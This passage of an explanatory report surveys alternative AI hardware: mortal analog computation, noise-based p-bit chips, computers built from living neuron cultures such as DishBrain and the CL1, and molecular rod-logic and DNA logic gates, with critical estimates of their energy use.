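Another approach is to keep backpropagation but tolerate an imperfect model of the device. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) describes one such method, called physics-aware training. The real device processes the input, and a computer measures the error in the device's output, then uses an approximate digital model to calculate how to change the settings. The calculated change only has to point in roughly the right direction, because any remaining error will show up in the next measurement.

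According to Momeni and colleagues, this has worked on optical, mechanical and electronic devices, including an optical system with 10,000 adjustable parameters. But an ordinary computer still has to run the model throughout training, so most of the energy savings come afterwards.

Equilibrium propagation lets the device do more of the training itself. It suits systems that settle into a state of low energy, as a network of springs does when it comes to rest. The engineer fixes the inputs and lets the system settle, then nudges the output towards the correct answer and lets the system settle again. Each connection changes according to the difference between its two states. A version on a D-Wave quantum annealer matched ordinary software at recognising handwritten digits, although it needed external memory to store the two states.

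Momeni and colleagues say that training through a device's own physics could eventually use 10,000 times less energy than training on GPUs. But they found in 2024 that no method for physical hardware had matched backpropagation at scale, and that it was "far from clear" whether local learning could do so beyond small laboratory demonstrations.

### What identical copies can share

Digital copies can pool what they learn because a given weight does the same job in every copy. Suppose a weight is 0.500. After processing different texts, one copy calculates that the weight should rise by 0.020 and another that it should fall by 0.010. Both raise it by the average, 0.005, so each learns from text that only the other has processed.

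Two mortal devices, whose programs cannot be copied, could not combine what they had learned by averaging their weights, because the same weight has different effects on each device. One device would have to teach the other through examples, with the student adjusting its weights until its outputs resembled the teacher's. Hinton calls this process slow and painful.

Hinton often compares human speech with digital exchange in bits. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton AI and Our Future*, a summary of one of his lectures, puts a spoken sentence at about 100 bits and an exchange between two digital agents at a billion. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he imagines copies with a trillion connections that exchange about a trillion bits. At 100 bits a sentence, a person speaking 200 words a minute in 20-word sentences conveys 1,000 bits a minute.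 Conveying a billion bits would take nearly two years of non-stop talking, and a trillion would take about 1,900 years.

These figures compare the sizes of messages, not the knowledge in them. A weight change can't contain more information about a text than the text does. At 100 bits per 20-word sentence, a million words hold about 5 million bits, so a copy that has read them can pass on at most 5 million bits about them, however many weights it sends.

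If 1,000 copies of a program each read a different million words and average their changes, every copy learns from a billion words, though perhaps less thoroughly than if it had read them all itself. A person who listened all day would need about 14 years to hear that many. The program's advantage grows with the number of copies.

Mortal machines could also teach one another much faster than people can. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a student can learn from all of these probabilities instead of just the chosen word. With 50,000 possible tokens and 8 bits for each probability, that is 400,000 bits per token, although most of the probabilities are close to zero and add little. Judging these machines by how slowly people teach through speech therefore overstates the disadvantage of not being able to copy programs. Having to train every new device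 separately is a more lasting problem.

### Why Hinton came to favour digital computers

By 2023 Hinton thought that large-scale digital computation was probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, because copies of a model can share what they learn and because backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. He credits sharing for chatbots' ability to learn thousands of times more than any one person. The sharing happens mainly during training, when thousands of chips work through different parts of the data and combine their changes to the weights after every step. Developers usually fix the weights before release, so the copies that talk to users don't normally pool information from their conversations.

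His preference has a condition, which TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes: "If energy is cheap, digital computation is just better". We can estimate roughly how cheap it would have to be. Let T be the energy needed to train a model once on digital chips, R the energy that each digital device then uses over its lifetime, and g the factor by which mortal hardware is more efficient. With N devices, the totals are

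digital: T + NR  mortal: N(T + R)/g

If N is large, mortal hardware uses less energy only when R exceeds T/(g − 1). Training Llama 3.1 8B took about 1,000 megawatt-hours. If mortal hardware were 10,000 times as efficient, R would have to exceed 100 kilowatt-hours, which a 20-watt digital device uses in about seven months of continuous running. If mortal hardware were only 100 times as efficient, the same device would have to run for more than 57 years.

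The calculation assumes that each mortal device learns from scratch and ends up as capable as the digital model. Good teaching could reduce the training each device needs, but no experiment has shown a mortal device learning language as well as the digital model. Mortal hardware looks most promising for small models in devices that run constantly on little power, such as sensors.

Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston are more optimistic in *Mortal Computation* (2023). They argue that AI with general abilities may need mortal computation, and that climate change makes its energy savings desirable. Those savings are a good reason to pursue it if engineers can achieve them. The claim that general abilities may require it has become harder to defend as copied digital models have become more capable.

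### Should engineers copy the brain's physics?

*The hardware is the software* (Laydevant, Wright and colleagues, 2023) argues that brains do not run software, because what they do follows from the physics of their parts. Giacomo Indiveri, a neuromorphic engineer, likewise says that the brain has no distinction between an abstract algorithm and the substrate that computes it (*Experts debate the possible paths to human-like AI*, Physics World, 2022).

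Lavdevant and colleagues advise engineers against imitating the brain's physics. They imagine the Lasans, intelligent beings on another planet who evolved the ability to produce and detect laser light. Human brains use about 35 times as much energy for communication as for computation, but light carries information efficiently over long distances, so Lasan brains would probably be organised quite differently. Engineers who copied a human brain's layout in optical hardware would be imposing a limitation that the hardware doesn't have.

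Lavdevant and colleagues' favourite example is the silicon retina, a light sensor that Carver Mead and colleagues developed. A real retina responds to the logarithm of brightness, and transistors can naturally do the same, so the imitation suited the material. By contrast, making an electronic device behave like an idealised neuron often takes extra circuits that waste energy. They suggest asking what evolution would have done with the engineer's material, and borrowing only the principles of the brain that would work in any material.

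This advice is sensible but doesn't clearly favour mortal hardware. Silicon is very good at fast, reliable switching, and Lavdevant and colleagues themselves attribute much of AI's progress to algorithms that suit digital chips. Relying on a device's natural physical behaviour also creates a new difficulty because, as Momeni and colleagues note, engineers often don't know which features such a device needs in order to learn an arbitrary task.

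### Chips that compute with noise

Some companies want to keep programs copyable while using the random motion of electrons in a circuit, which digital designers try to suppress. Their chips use this motion to draw random samples, which many AI programs need. An image generator, for instance, starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in steps that often involve more random numbers.

A common building block is the probabilistic bit, or p-bit, which keeps switching at random between −1 and +1. Its neighbours and its own settings determine a total input I, and the probability of +1 is

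P = (1 + tanh I)/2

A p-bit is +1 half the time when its input is 0 and about 88% of the time when its input is 1. As a network of p-bits keeps updating, some patterns appear more often than others. Training adjusts the connections so that the common patterns resemble the data.

Extropic, an American start-up, has finished designing a chip called Z1. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) reports that the chip has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 others, and draws less than 1 watt. The chip therefore has at most about 2.2 million connections, compared with billions of weights in a language model. The company plans to offer early access in 2027. It already offers a GPU-based simulator of the chip and plans to release software that translates general programs for the chip, so a program need not be tied to one device.

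Extropic claims up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs "for the right workloads". The claim goes back to *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025), in which a team from the company analysed a proposed system on a simple image task. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* says the results rest on simulations and tests of one random-number circuit. In Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, Extropic's founder, Guillaume Verdon, gives a lower figure, about 100-fold, for niche applications.

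Normal Computing, another start-up, first tested its noise-based chip, CN101, in August 2025. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds the project. Its *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) reports that the chip worked and that the company is aiming for a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency, but ARIA also says that nobody yet knows how far the approach can scale. In *AI Inference Needs New Hardware*, Normal Computing criticises p-bits because users have to train new models for them.

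The theory is unfinished too. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026), which has a co-author at Normal Computing, notes that researchers still lack a full account of the resources such computations require. Whitelam (2026), in *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, simulated a noise-based computer that classified data as well as a simple neural network and came within 40% of a thermodynamic limit on efficiency. A physical version would also need energy for its control circuits.

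Noise can also be combined with forward-forward learning. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) used units that switch randomly between two values and reached 43–44% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with about 57% for backpropagation.

The best university measurement comes from Aadit, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*. They built a million p-bits from 18 reconfigurable digital chips, which together made a trillion updates per second. Its answers improved at about the same rate per round of updates as those of a GPU running the same problem. The task was a physics problem rather than an AI program: finding low-energy arrangements of two-valued elements whose connections can't all be satisfied at once. The team isn't entirely disinterested, because its leader, Kerem Çamsarı, co-founded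 a company to sell such hardware, according to UC Santa Barbara's page of the same name. The machine generates its random numbers digitally, so it can't show whether thermal noise would save energy. Aadit and colleagues emphasise that the connection strengths stay in memory beside the circuits that use them. That arrangement works equally well with programs that anyone can copy.

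## Can living nerve cells serve as computer hardware?

Living neurons are the most literal form of Hinton's mortal hardware, because whatever a culture of them learns is lost when the cells die. Published experiments show that cultured neurons can change how they respond when feedback depends on what they do. But the tasks have been very simple, and the equipment that keeps the cells alive uses far more energy than the cells themselves. Cortical Labs, an Australian company that sells computers containing human neurons, goes beyond this evidence when it claims that its systems need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks".

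### How neurons connect to a computer

Most groups start with skin or blood cells from an adult donor. They reprogram these into stem cells, which can become almost any tissue, and then add chemicals that turn them into neurons. The process takes about three months. On a flat surface, the neurons spread into a thin layer and connect to one another without help. If the stem cells grow as a clump instead, they form an organoid, a small lump of tissue that contains several kinds of brain cell.

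The tissue sits on a multi-electrode array, a plate dotted with tiny metal contacts. A brief voltage pulse from a contact makes nearby neurons more likely to fire, and a neuron that fires slightly changes the voltage at the nearest contact. *The Physical Basis of Prediction* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which some electrodes deliver sensory input and others record motor output. In software, an encoder turns information such as the position of a ball into pulses at a certain place and rate, and a decoder counts the neurons' spikes and converts the counts into an action.

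"Training" can mean two things here. In closed-loop training, the experimenters keep the encoder and decoder fixed and stimulate the cells differently after good and bad actions, hoping the synapses will change. In reservoir computing, they train a program to interpret the cells' responses, without training the cells themselves. Both methods can improve a system's score, but only closed-loop training requires the cells to learn the task.

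Closed-loop work is more than 20 years old. *Emerging brain organoids* credits Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom with an early demonstration that cultured neurons from a rat's cortex could learn to give a chosen response to a stimulus.

### DishBrain and Pong

In the best-known experiment, DishBrain, neurons controlled the paddle in a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, placed about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human ones on each array. The game worked like this:

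1. Pulses at one of eight sites show where the ball is relative to the paddle. They speed up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approaches.
2. Every 10 milliseconds, the software counts spikes in two "motor" regions. More activity in one moves the paddle up, and more in the other moves it down.
3. If the paddle hits the ball, all eight sites pulse together, 100 times a second, for a tenth of a second.
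4. If the paddle misses, the sites deliver stronger pulses at random places and times for four seconds. After a pause, the ball restarts in a random direction.

This feedback rule comes from the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-authored the paper. According to the principle, living systems act to make their inputs more predictable. If so, the neurons should come to avoid misses, because each miss is followed by unpredictable noise.

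Kagan and colleagues ran 399 sessions of 20 minutes and compared the average number of hits per rally in the first five minutes with the average in the last 15. The average rose in the 11 human and 9 mouse cultures. It didn't rise on arrays with nutrient fluid but no cells, in simulations that moved the paddle at random, or in cultures that controlled the paddle without receiving any input. Human cells started out worse than the empty arrays, so part of their gain was just catching up, but both kinds of cell averaged more hits per rally than every control group in the last 15 minutes.

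The effect was moderate. If the reported statistics come from paired tests and the changes follow a bell curve, about four in five sessions with human cells improved, and nearly three in four with mouse cells. The tests appear to treat sessions as independent, although the 138 sessions with human cells used only 11 cultures, so the result is less certain than the statistics suggest.

Another 486 sessions tested the feedback. When the ball bounced on after a miss, the cultures didn't improve. When silence replaced the pulses, the cultures did somewhat better than with no feedback, but only the full feedback produced a significant improvement over time. This is the best evidence that the cells were responding to the consequences of their actions. The learning didn't clearly last, though, and over three days of testing the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

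The decoder had no trained weights, but the software did rescale the activity of each motor region towards a common level, because otherwise a culture with uneven activity drove the paddle straight to one side. In a pilot study, the team also found that a filter was letting the array record some of its own pulses as spikes, and they replaced the filter before the main experiment.

In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, thirty researchers (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) objected to the paper's claims, particularly the statement that the neurons displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, which the original paper defines as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal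 processes. Most readers would take the word to mean that the cells felt something, but Kagan told Scientific American that they showed no signs of consciousness. A neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre described the results more plainly as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

A harder problem for claims of intelligence is that a non-living gel evidently can get better at Pong too. In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) connected a water-filled polymer to the game and found that it improved over time compared with controls. Pulses quickly draw ions towards the electrodes, and the ions take much longer to spread out again, so earlier pulses affect the response to later ones. The neurons may well do more than this.

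### Brainoware

Cai, Ao and colleagues (2023) used an organoid as a reservoir in a system called Brainoware. If a pulse leaves the tissue active for about a second, two pulses half a second apart will produce a different pattern of spikes from two pulses three seconds apart, because the second pulse of the closer pair arrives while the tissue is still active. A program can learn to tell the two rhythms apart using a weighted sum of the electrodes' spike counts. The weights hold what the program has learned about the task, while the tissue provides a short memory and a complicated response.

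Guo, who led the project, says that silicon hardware supplied the input and output layers, and that the team trained the output layer. The main test used 240 recordings of eight people speaking Japanese vowels, and the system had to identify the speaker. According to Neuroscience News' *Innovative Brain Cell Chips Unlock New Horizons in Speech Recognition*, accuracy reached about 78% after training, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It had been about 51% two days earlier. Repeated stimulation may have changed the organoid's connections during those two days, but the trained program could already identify the speaker in about half the recordings at the start.

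ScienceAlert's *Scientists built a functional computer with human brain tissue* reports that Brainoware was slightly less accurate than conventional hardware running AI. Almost any material with a rich enough response can serve as a reservoir. Strong and colleagues mention ripples in water, which other researchers have used to analyse images. An organoid would have to beat cheaper reservoirs, as well as chance, to show that living tissue is worth the trouble.

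### The CL1 and FinalSpark

Cortical Labs' current product, the CL1, holds a culture of about 200,000 human neurons in a sealed box with its own life support. Jacobs reports in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* that the company shipped the first 115 units in 2025 and has shown one playing the shooting game Doom. The demonstration doesn't show how much of the play came from the neurons.

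*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute, gives much better evidence. The researchers used 26 cultures to steer a simulated agent towards food on a grid of 36 squares. A sensor detects whether the smell is strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The encoder converts this into a pulse rate at the centre of the array, and three outer regions compete to turn the agent left, move it forward or turn it right. The feedback resembles DishBrain's, with regular bursts after a good move and random pulses otherwise.

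Zhou and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of pulse settings over 4,000 hours and found 12 that worked consistently. In the best 1% of results, the culture's action matched the sensor 39% of the time in the first of five episodes and 53% in the last. In the best 10%, the figure rose from 35% to 42%. Guessing would give 33%, and arrays without cells stayed near 10%. The encoder and decoder didn't change during a trial, so any real learning must have happened in the cells, although software had found the settings that made it possible.

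These figures are hard to interpret because the best results were selected afterwards. Cultures drift, so even without learning, some would by chance match the sensor more often over time and others less often. Results selected for high scores would therefore tend to rise, and those selected for low scores would tend to fall. The preprint reports this pattern, with the worst 1% falling from 21% to 16%. As a control, the team reassigned the output regions to different actions, and the upward trend disappeared on average. But they did this with recordings they had already selected, instead of selecting the best again under each new assignment. Settings found with some cultures also worked with others, which supports real learning because it is hard to explain by chance.

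Given the same number of steps, the cultures scored 18–25% higher than DQN, a standard way of training a neural network by trial and error. DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. However, DQN is a poor choice for a task with three sensor readings and three actions. A program could learn the whole task with a table of nine numbers, and a three-line rule would solve it without learning. Zhou and colleagues left out these simpler methods because they wanted a comparison that captured more complex learning.

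Other CL1 users have turned to reservoir computing. Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak!* reports that a September 2026 preprint from a group at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln found that the CL1 has the short-term memory and complex response that a reservoir needs. The group also had it play the racing game Mario Kart. One member said that training the neurons to do the whole task could take days, compared with minutes for the reservoir method. The reservoir method is faster because the learning happens in software instead of in the cells.

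FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents access to organoids over the internet. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* describes its platform as 16 organoids that researchers can use at any hour, with pumps, cameras and equipment for electrical and chemical stimulation. A group at the University of Bristol has used organoids to recognise Braille letters from a touch sensor. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* reports 61% accuracy with one organoid and 83% with the combined responses of three. The organoids received no feedback on their responses, so this result also depends on the software that interprets those responses.

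### Keeping the tissue alive and reading it

| System | Neurons | Electrodes | Reported life |
|---|---|---|---|
| DishBrain (Kagan and colleagues) | 800,000 to a million | 1,024 recording, 8 stimulating | Over 3 months |
| CL1 (Jacobs) | About 200,000 | 59 | Up to 6 months |
| FinalSpark organoid | About 10,000 | 8 | Over 100 days |

A CL1 has one electrode for about every 3,400 neurons, so the computer can record and influence only a small part of the culture's activity. Newer arrays have thousands of electrodes, but stimulating through each one separately is harder than recording. DishBrain's array had about 26,000 electrodes, but the team could control only eight independently in the layout they needed.

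The CL1's electronics respond in under a millisecond, according to Jacobs, but the cells take much longer. With the best settings in the navigation study, each decision took 2 to 4 seconds of stimulation, followed by feedback lasting twice as long. The culture therefore chose one of three actions every 6 to 12 seconds.

Cultures also differ in ways that engineers can't fully control. In DishBrain, cultures with very uneven activity never outperformed the controls. Zhou and colleagues dealt with the variation by testing each setting on several cultures and averaging the scores. A culture that dies takes months to replace, and DishBrain's cells didn't survive sessions of more than an hour and a half, probably because the warm fluid evaporated and became too salty.

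Thicker tissue would hold more neurons, but oxygen can't get far into it. In a ball of tissue without blood vessels, oxygen reaches the centre only if the radius is less than

R = √(6DC/q)

where C is the concentration of oxygen at the surface, D measures how easily it spreads through the tissue, and q is the rate at which the cells use it up. With ordinary air above the fluid and cells as active as those of an adult brain, R is about 0.3 millimetres. That is roughly a ten-millionth of the brain's volume. Doubling the oxygen increases the radius by only 40%. Young tissue uses less oxygen, so organoids can grow to a few millimetres, but their centres often die. A brain solves the problem with a dense network of blood vessels, and *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* treats vessels as one of the field's main engineering tasks, together with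 making organoids more uniform.

### Energy, including life support

If we divide the brain's 20 watts equally among its 86 billion neurons, 200,000 of them would use about 0.05 milliwatts. Zhou and colleagues measured 67 CL1 units over two days and found that the median unit drew 22.7 watts, including life support and the electronics that communicate with the cells. That is slightly more than a whole human brain uses, and about half a million times the estimate for 200,000 neurons.

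At this power, one decision in the navigation task, such as whether to turn left, takes 140 to 270 joules, about as much energy as the GPUs in Chung and colleagues' tests used to generate an average chat reply. The CL1 figure excludes the energy used to grow the cells for months and to make their nutrient fluid.

Zhou and colleagues argue that operations per joule is the wrong measure for neurons, because neurons don't do arithmetic and nobody knows how to count what they do instead. The objection is reasonable, but measuring energy per completed task avoids it. They mention that a GPU workstation can draw around 600 watts. A fairer comparison for this task is a microcontroller, a tiny computer that costs a dollar or two and could run the three-line rule on a few milliwatts.

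Life support needn't grow in proportion to the number of neurons, so larger systems should use less power per neuron. But even if one CL1 could support 1,000 times as many neurons on the same power, the neurons would still account for only about 0.2% of that power. The energy argument for living hardware therefore depends on vastly larger cultures, which can't currently be supplied with enough oxygen.

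So far, companies have added more boxes instead. A rack of 20 CL1s has been running at the National University of Singapore's medical school since August 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) notes that the partners hope to do part of AI's work with much less power, but that no published benchmark supports the claim. In November, Cortical Labs announced HIVE, a system of 15 linked units. *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that early experiments suggest it could beat conventional AI at certain tasks. Linking units gives the software more cultures to work with, but neurons in different boxes don't form synapses with each other, and each box needs its own life support.

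### The organoid intelligence programme

Thomas Hartung of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues coined the term "organoid intelligence" for the effort to compute with brain organoids. They held a first workshop in February 2022, and *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues, 2023) set out a research programme. *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* lists the basic aims as getting organoids to store information and carry out tasks, and studying how this changes their connections. Hartung wanted to enlarge the organoids from about 50,000 cells to 10 million. He said that it could take decades to match any kind of computer.

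The researchers see ethics as a possible constraint. In a commentary on Brainoware, described by ScienceAlert, researchers at Johns Hopkins stress the ethical questions that such systems raise. No one has shown that today's cultures feel anything, but if larger organoids showed signs of feeling, ethical rules could limit the increase in size that the programme needs.

*Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* lists the programme's larger ambitions as faster decisions, continual learning and high energy efficiency, and counts Brainoware as a milestone. Organoids can now take in signals and help to classify them, which meets part of the basic aims, but the larger ambitions are a long way off. The CL1 takes seconds to make a simple choice and draws as much power as a brain. The Nebraska group says that a CL1 still remembered Mario Kart after training on other tasks, which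 would be evidence of continual learning, but it hasn't yet published this result, and some of that memory could lie in the saved output layer.

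## Would molecular computers work like cells or like small mechanical devices?

Nerve cells must be kept alive, but many of the molecules inside them keep working in a test tube. Some of these molecules are machines, such as the ribosome, which is about 25 nanometres across, roughly half the distance between neighbouring transistor gates on an advanced chip. A computer with parts this size or smaller would take miniaturisation about as far as it can go, and engineers disagree about how to make one. Drexler proposed rigid parts that slide and turn like those of a mechanical calculator. The physicist Richard Jones would rather use soft molecules that drift, fold and stick together, as they do in cells.

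### How rod logic computes

Drexler wants to build with diamond and similar stiff materials. A tool would press a reactive molecular fragment against an exact spot on the workpiece, where it would bond, and would repeat this until every atom was in place. He applied the idea to computers in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991).

His best-known design, rod logic, uses rods about a nanometre wide that slide in a solid housing and cross each other at right angles. The rods carry knobs, and a knob on one rod can block another rod. Freitas explains that this blocking is the basis for all the logic. One example is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone. A gate of this kind could work as follows:

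1. Two input rods, A and B, cross an output rod. An input rod at rest means 0, and one that has slid forward means 1.
2. At rest, each input rod has a knob in the output rod's way. Sliding forward moves the knob clear.
3. The clock pulls on the output rod through a spring. If A or B is at rest, the output rod stays where it is and the spring stretches.
4. If A and B have both slid forward, the output rod moves. For this rod, moving means 0 and staying put means 1, so the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1.

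According to Drexler's figures, which Freitas gives, a processor with a million such gates would fit in a cube 400 nanometres wide, perform about a billion operations per second and use 60 nanowatts. That is roughly 1.7 x 10^16 operations per joule, or 12,000 times as many as an H100 performs with 16-bit numbers, although one step of a simple processor isn't quite the same as a 16-bit multiplication. The H100's 700 watts could power about 12 billion of these processors, with a total volume of less than a cubic millimetre. In practice they would need more space, because a solid block of them would give off about a megawatt of heat per cubic centimetre.

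Each gate would use about 1.3 x 10^-23 joules per cycle, less than a two-hundredth of the Landauer limit. This is possible in principle because the gates don't erase information. The processor's 10,000 registers do, and they would account for about half of its power if each erased one bit per cycle. In *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10^-24 joules* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle put rod logic at about 10^-21 joules per operation, nearly 80 times as much. Estimates for a machine that nobody has built can easily change this much with the details of the design.

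The case for rod logic rests on its size and energy use rather than its speed. A push travels along a diamond rod at the speed of sound in diamond, about 10 kilometres per second, while electronic signals can approach the speed of light. Freitas accepts that electronic devices might switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than mechanical ones.

### A computer made of links and hinges

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes a simpler design whose logic needs only stiff bars, called links, and hinges, with no sliding rods, gears or springs.

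Its basic mechanism is the lock, which has two frames, one above the other. Each frame can stand upright (0) or lean to the right (1), but they can't both lean at once. A bar of the same length as their sides connects them. While both frames are upright, the bar is parallel to the sides of both. If the upper frame leans, the bar tilts with it and is no longer parallel to the sides of the lower frame, so the lower frame jams.

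The other mechanism, the balance, is a link that the clock pushes at its middle. If a lock holds one end still, the other end must move, so the locks determine where the push goes next. A few locks and balances make a NAND gate. Each bit has two links, one that moves for 0 and one that moves for 1.

One molecular lock would contain 120,695 atoms and measure 27 by 32 by 7 nanometres, nearly 400 times the volume of a rod-logic gate. Merkle and colleagues calculate that at 100 million cycles per second, each joint would lose about 2.4 x 10^-27 joules to friction, and the whole lock would lose about ten times that, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the Landauer limit. The friction figure comes from simulated joints, because nobody can yet make real ones and measure them. *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (2017) describes the method, which infers the drag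 on a joint from its random fluctuations.

Friction may be only a small part of the energy lost. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022), in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, point out that the parts of mechanical gates have to start and stop repeatedly, and that springs don't return all the energy of that motion. Merkle and colleagues assume, conservatively, that half of the lock's mass moves at up to 6.3 metres per second, which gives it about 1.8 x 10^-20 joules. Losing a thousandth of this in each cycle would waste about 700 times as much energy as friction in the joints. The total would still be less than a hundredth of the Landauer limit, so the design could lose far more energy than its friction figure suggests and still use less than any ordinary transistor.

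Engineers could make the same mechanism now at a much larger scale. Merkle and colleagues estimate that a chip 2.8 centimetres wide, made with standard micromachining, could hold the equivalent of 2,200 transistors, about as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971. By Freitas's figures, a rod-logic processor of similar complexity would fit in a cube 33 nanometres wide. Nearly all the promised advantage therefore depends on manufacturing the molecular parts.

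### Jones's objection

Jones argued in Physics World (2004) that designs that work well at everyday sizes work less well as they shrink, because different forces become important.

Viscosity matters more than momentum for a very small object in water. A swimmer who stops kicking glides for a metre or two, but a device 100 nanometres wide that moved its own width every millisecond would, without propulsion, stop within far less than the width of an atom. Water molecules would also constantly jostle the device and bend its parts. Surfaces attract each other strongly at this scale, so the device might stick to the first thing it touched, and its moving parts might seize up.

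Cells use these effects. Random motion and stickiness bring matching molecules together, and many proteins work by changing shape. Drexler reasoned that if evolution could make such good machines from soft materials, engineers using diamond should do much better. Jones replied that evolution has already optimised life for the physics of this scale. He recommended taking components such as molecular motors and DNA out of cells, and later applying the same principles to synthetic materials.

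Jones granted that Drexler's approach doesn't break any physical law, but called it "the least likely to deliver results". One of his reasons was that silicon had a huge industry behind it, while rigid molecular machinery had neither accumulated experience nor commercial demand to drive the research.

In a later article, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 and quoted by the Foresight Institute, Jones suggested that rigid machines might work only in a vacuum at low temperatures, in which case their economic importance would be "virtually nil". This is a reasonable conclusion about medical robots, which have to work in blood, but not about computers, which can run inside a sealed vacuum chamber. Many quantum computers already run close to absolute zero. Removing a joule of heat from a machine at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, takes at least 3 joules of work, and real refrigerators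 need several times more. If rod logic were anywhere near 12,000 times as efficient as an H100, it would still be far more efficient after counting the energy used for cooling.

### Freitas and Merkle's reply

In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, a letter responding to the IEEE Spectrum article, Freitas and Merkle (2008) called Jones's difficulties well-known research challenges, "not showstoppers". They argued that gears would run inside sealed housings, where proteins from the body could not jam them. Friction could be very low between surfaces whose atoms have different spacings, because the bumps on one surface can't all settle into the hollows of the other at once. Experiments had already demonstrated this effect, called superlubricity. They also denied that the field had failed after 15 years of intense research, saying that diamond-like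 machinery had received "zero years" of it.

A housing keeps out water and proteins but not heat, so the parts still shake. If s is the stiffness of a part's support (the force needed to displace it by a given distance), its typical displacement is

x = √(kT/s)

Merkle and colleagues calculate a sideways stiffness of 13 newtons per metre for one of their joints. At room temperature, the joint would shake by about 0.018 nanometres, or a ninth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. A support with a hundredth of the stiffness would let the part shake ten times as far, which is more than the length of the bond. The stiff materials Drexler prefers therefore largely answer the objection for a single part. But ten equally stiff parts joined in a row have a tenth of the stiffness of one, so the end of the row shakes about three times as far.

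Seet and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated mechanical gates with thermal noise. A single NAND gate in air at room temperature, running at 1.44 billion cycles per second, made no errors in 120,000 trials. When they connected gates directly, the output was wrong 4.6% of the time with two gates and 12.9% with three. They attribute these errors to the chain's lower stiffness and to signals that may not reach the later gates before those gates have to act.

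To fix this, they kept each gate disconnected from the next until a wedge had pushed its output firmly into position. They then simulated a working half-adder, a circuit that adds two one-bit numbers. This requires controlling each layer of gates separately, which complicates the machine. The simulated parts are beads that stand for clusters of atoms, not real molecules, and Seet and colleagues say that chemists cannot yet make such gates efficiently. Thermal motion is thus a serious constraint on the design, as Jones said, but these results don't suggest that it rules out a mechanical computer.

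### What atom-by-atom construction has achieved

Supporters of Drexler's approach can also reply that scientists already position atoms at room temperature, using probe microscopes with needles that end in just one or a few atoms. Freitas describes a 1996 experiment in which James Gimzewski and colleagues at IBM pushed balls of 60 carbon atoms along a copper surface, like beads on an abacus. In 2005, researchers in Osaka rearranged single tin atoms in a germanium surface at room temperature to spell "Sn", the chemical symbol for tin.

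These experiments show that thermal motion does not make atomic precision impossible. However, they rely on a microscope that fills a laboratory bench to hold the needle steady. A molecular arm would have to keep itself steady and form strong bonds in three dimensions, instead of moving atoms across a flat surface.

Some of the most impressive later results are electronic. In 2012, a group in Sydney made a transistor around a single phosphorus atom. The group used a microscope's needle to strip hydrogen from chosen spots on a silicon surface so that phosphorus could attach there. In 2022, the group reported a circuit of ten clusters of phosphorus atoms that imitated the behaviour of electrons in a molecule. Between those two results, researchers in Delft stored a kilobyte of data in the positions of chlorine atoms on copper. All three devices needed low temperatures.

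Building a useful machine this way would also take too long. Drexler's processor would weigh about 10^-16 kilograms, roughly the mass of 5 billion carbon atoms, so a needle that placed one atom per second would need about 160 years to finish it. Drexler proposes having vast numbers of molecular tools work in parallel, but someone has to make the first ones. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) collects proposals for molecular machines and illustrates each with an animation. Researchers have shown that they can place atoms precisely, but they are still a long way from building a mechanical processor.

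### A logic gate made of DNA

DNA computing follows Jones's advice closely and has produced many working circuits. A strand of DNA is a chain of four chemical units, abbreviated A, T, C and G. A bonds with T, and C with G, so two strands stick together if their sequences match in this way. IEEE Spectrum's *How to Make an Artificial Neural Net With DNA* describes how one strand can knock another off its partner, a process called strand displacement. An AND gate can use it like this:

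1. The gate is a long strand with two shorter strands, the cover and the output, attached to it. A few units at one end of the long strand are bare.
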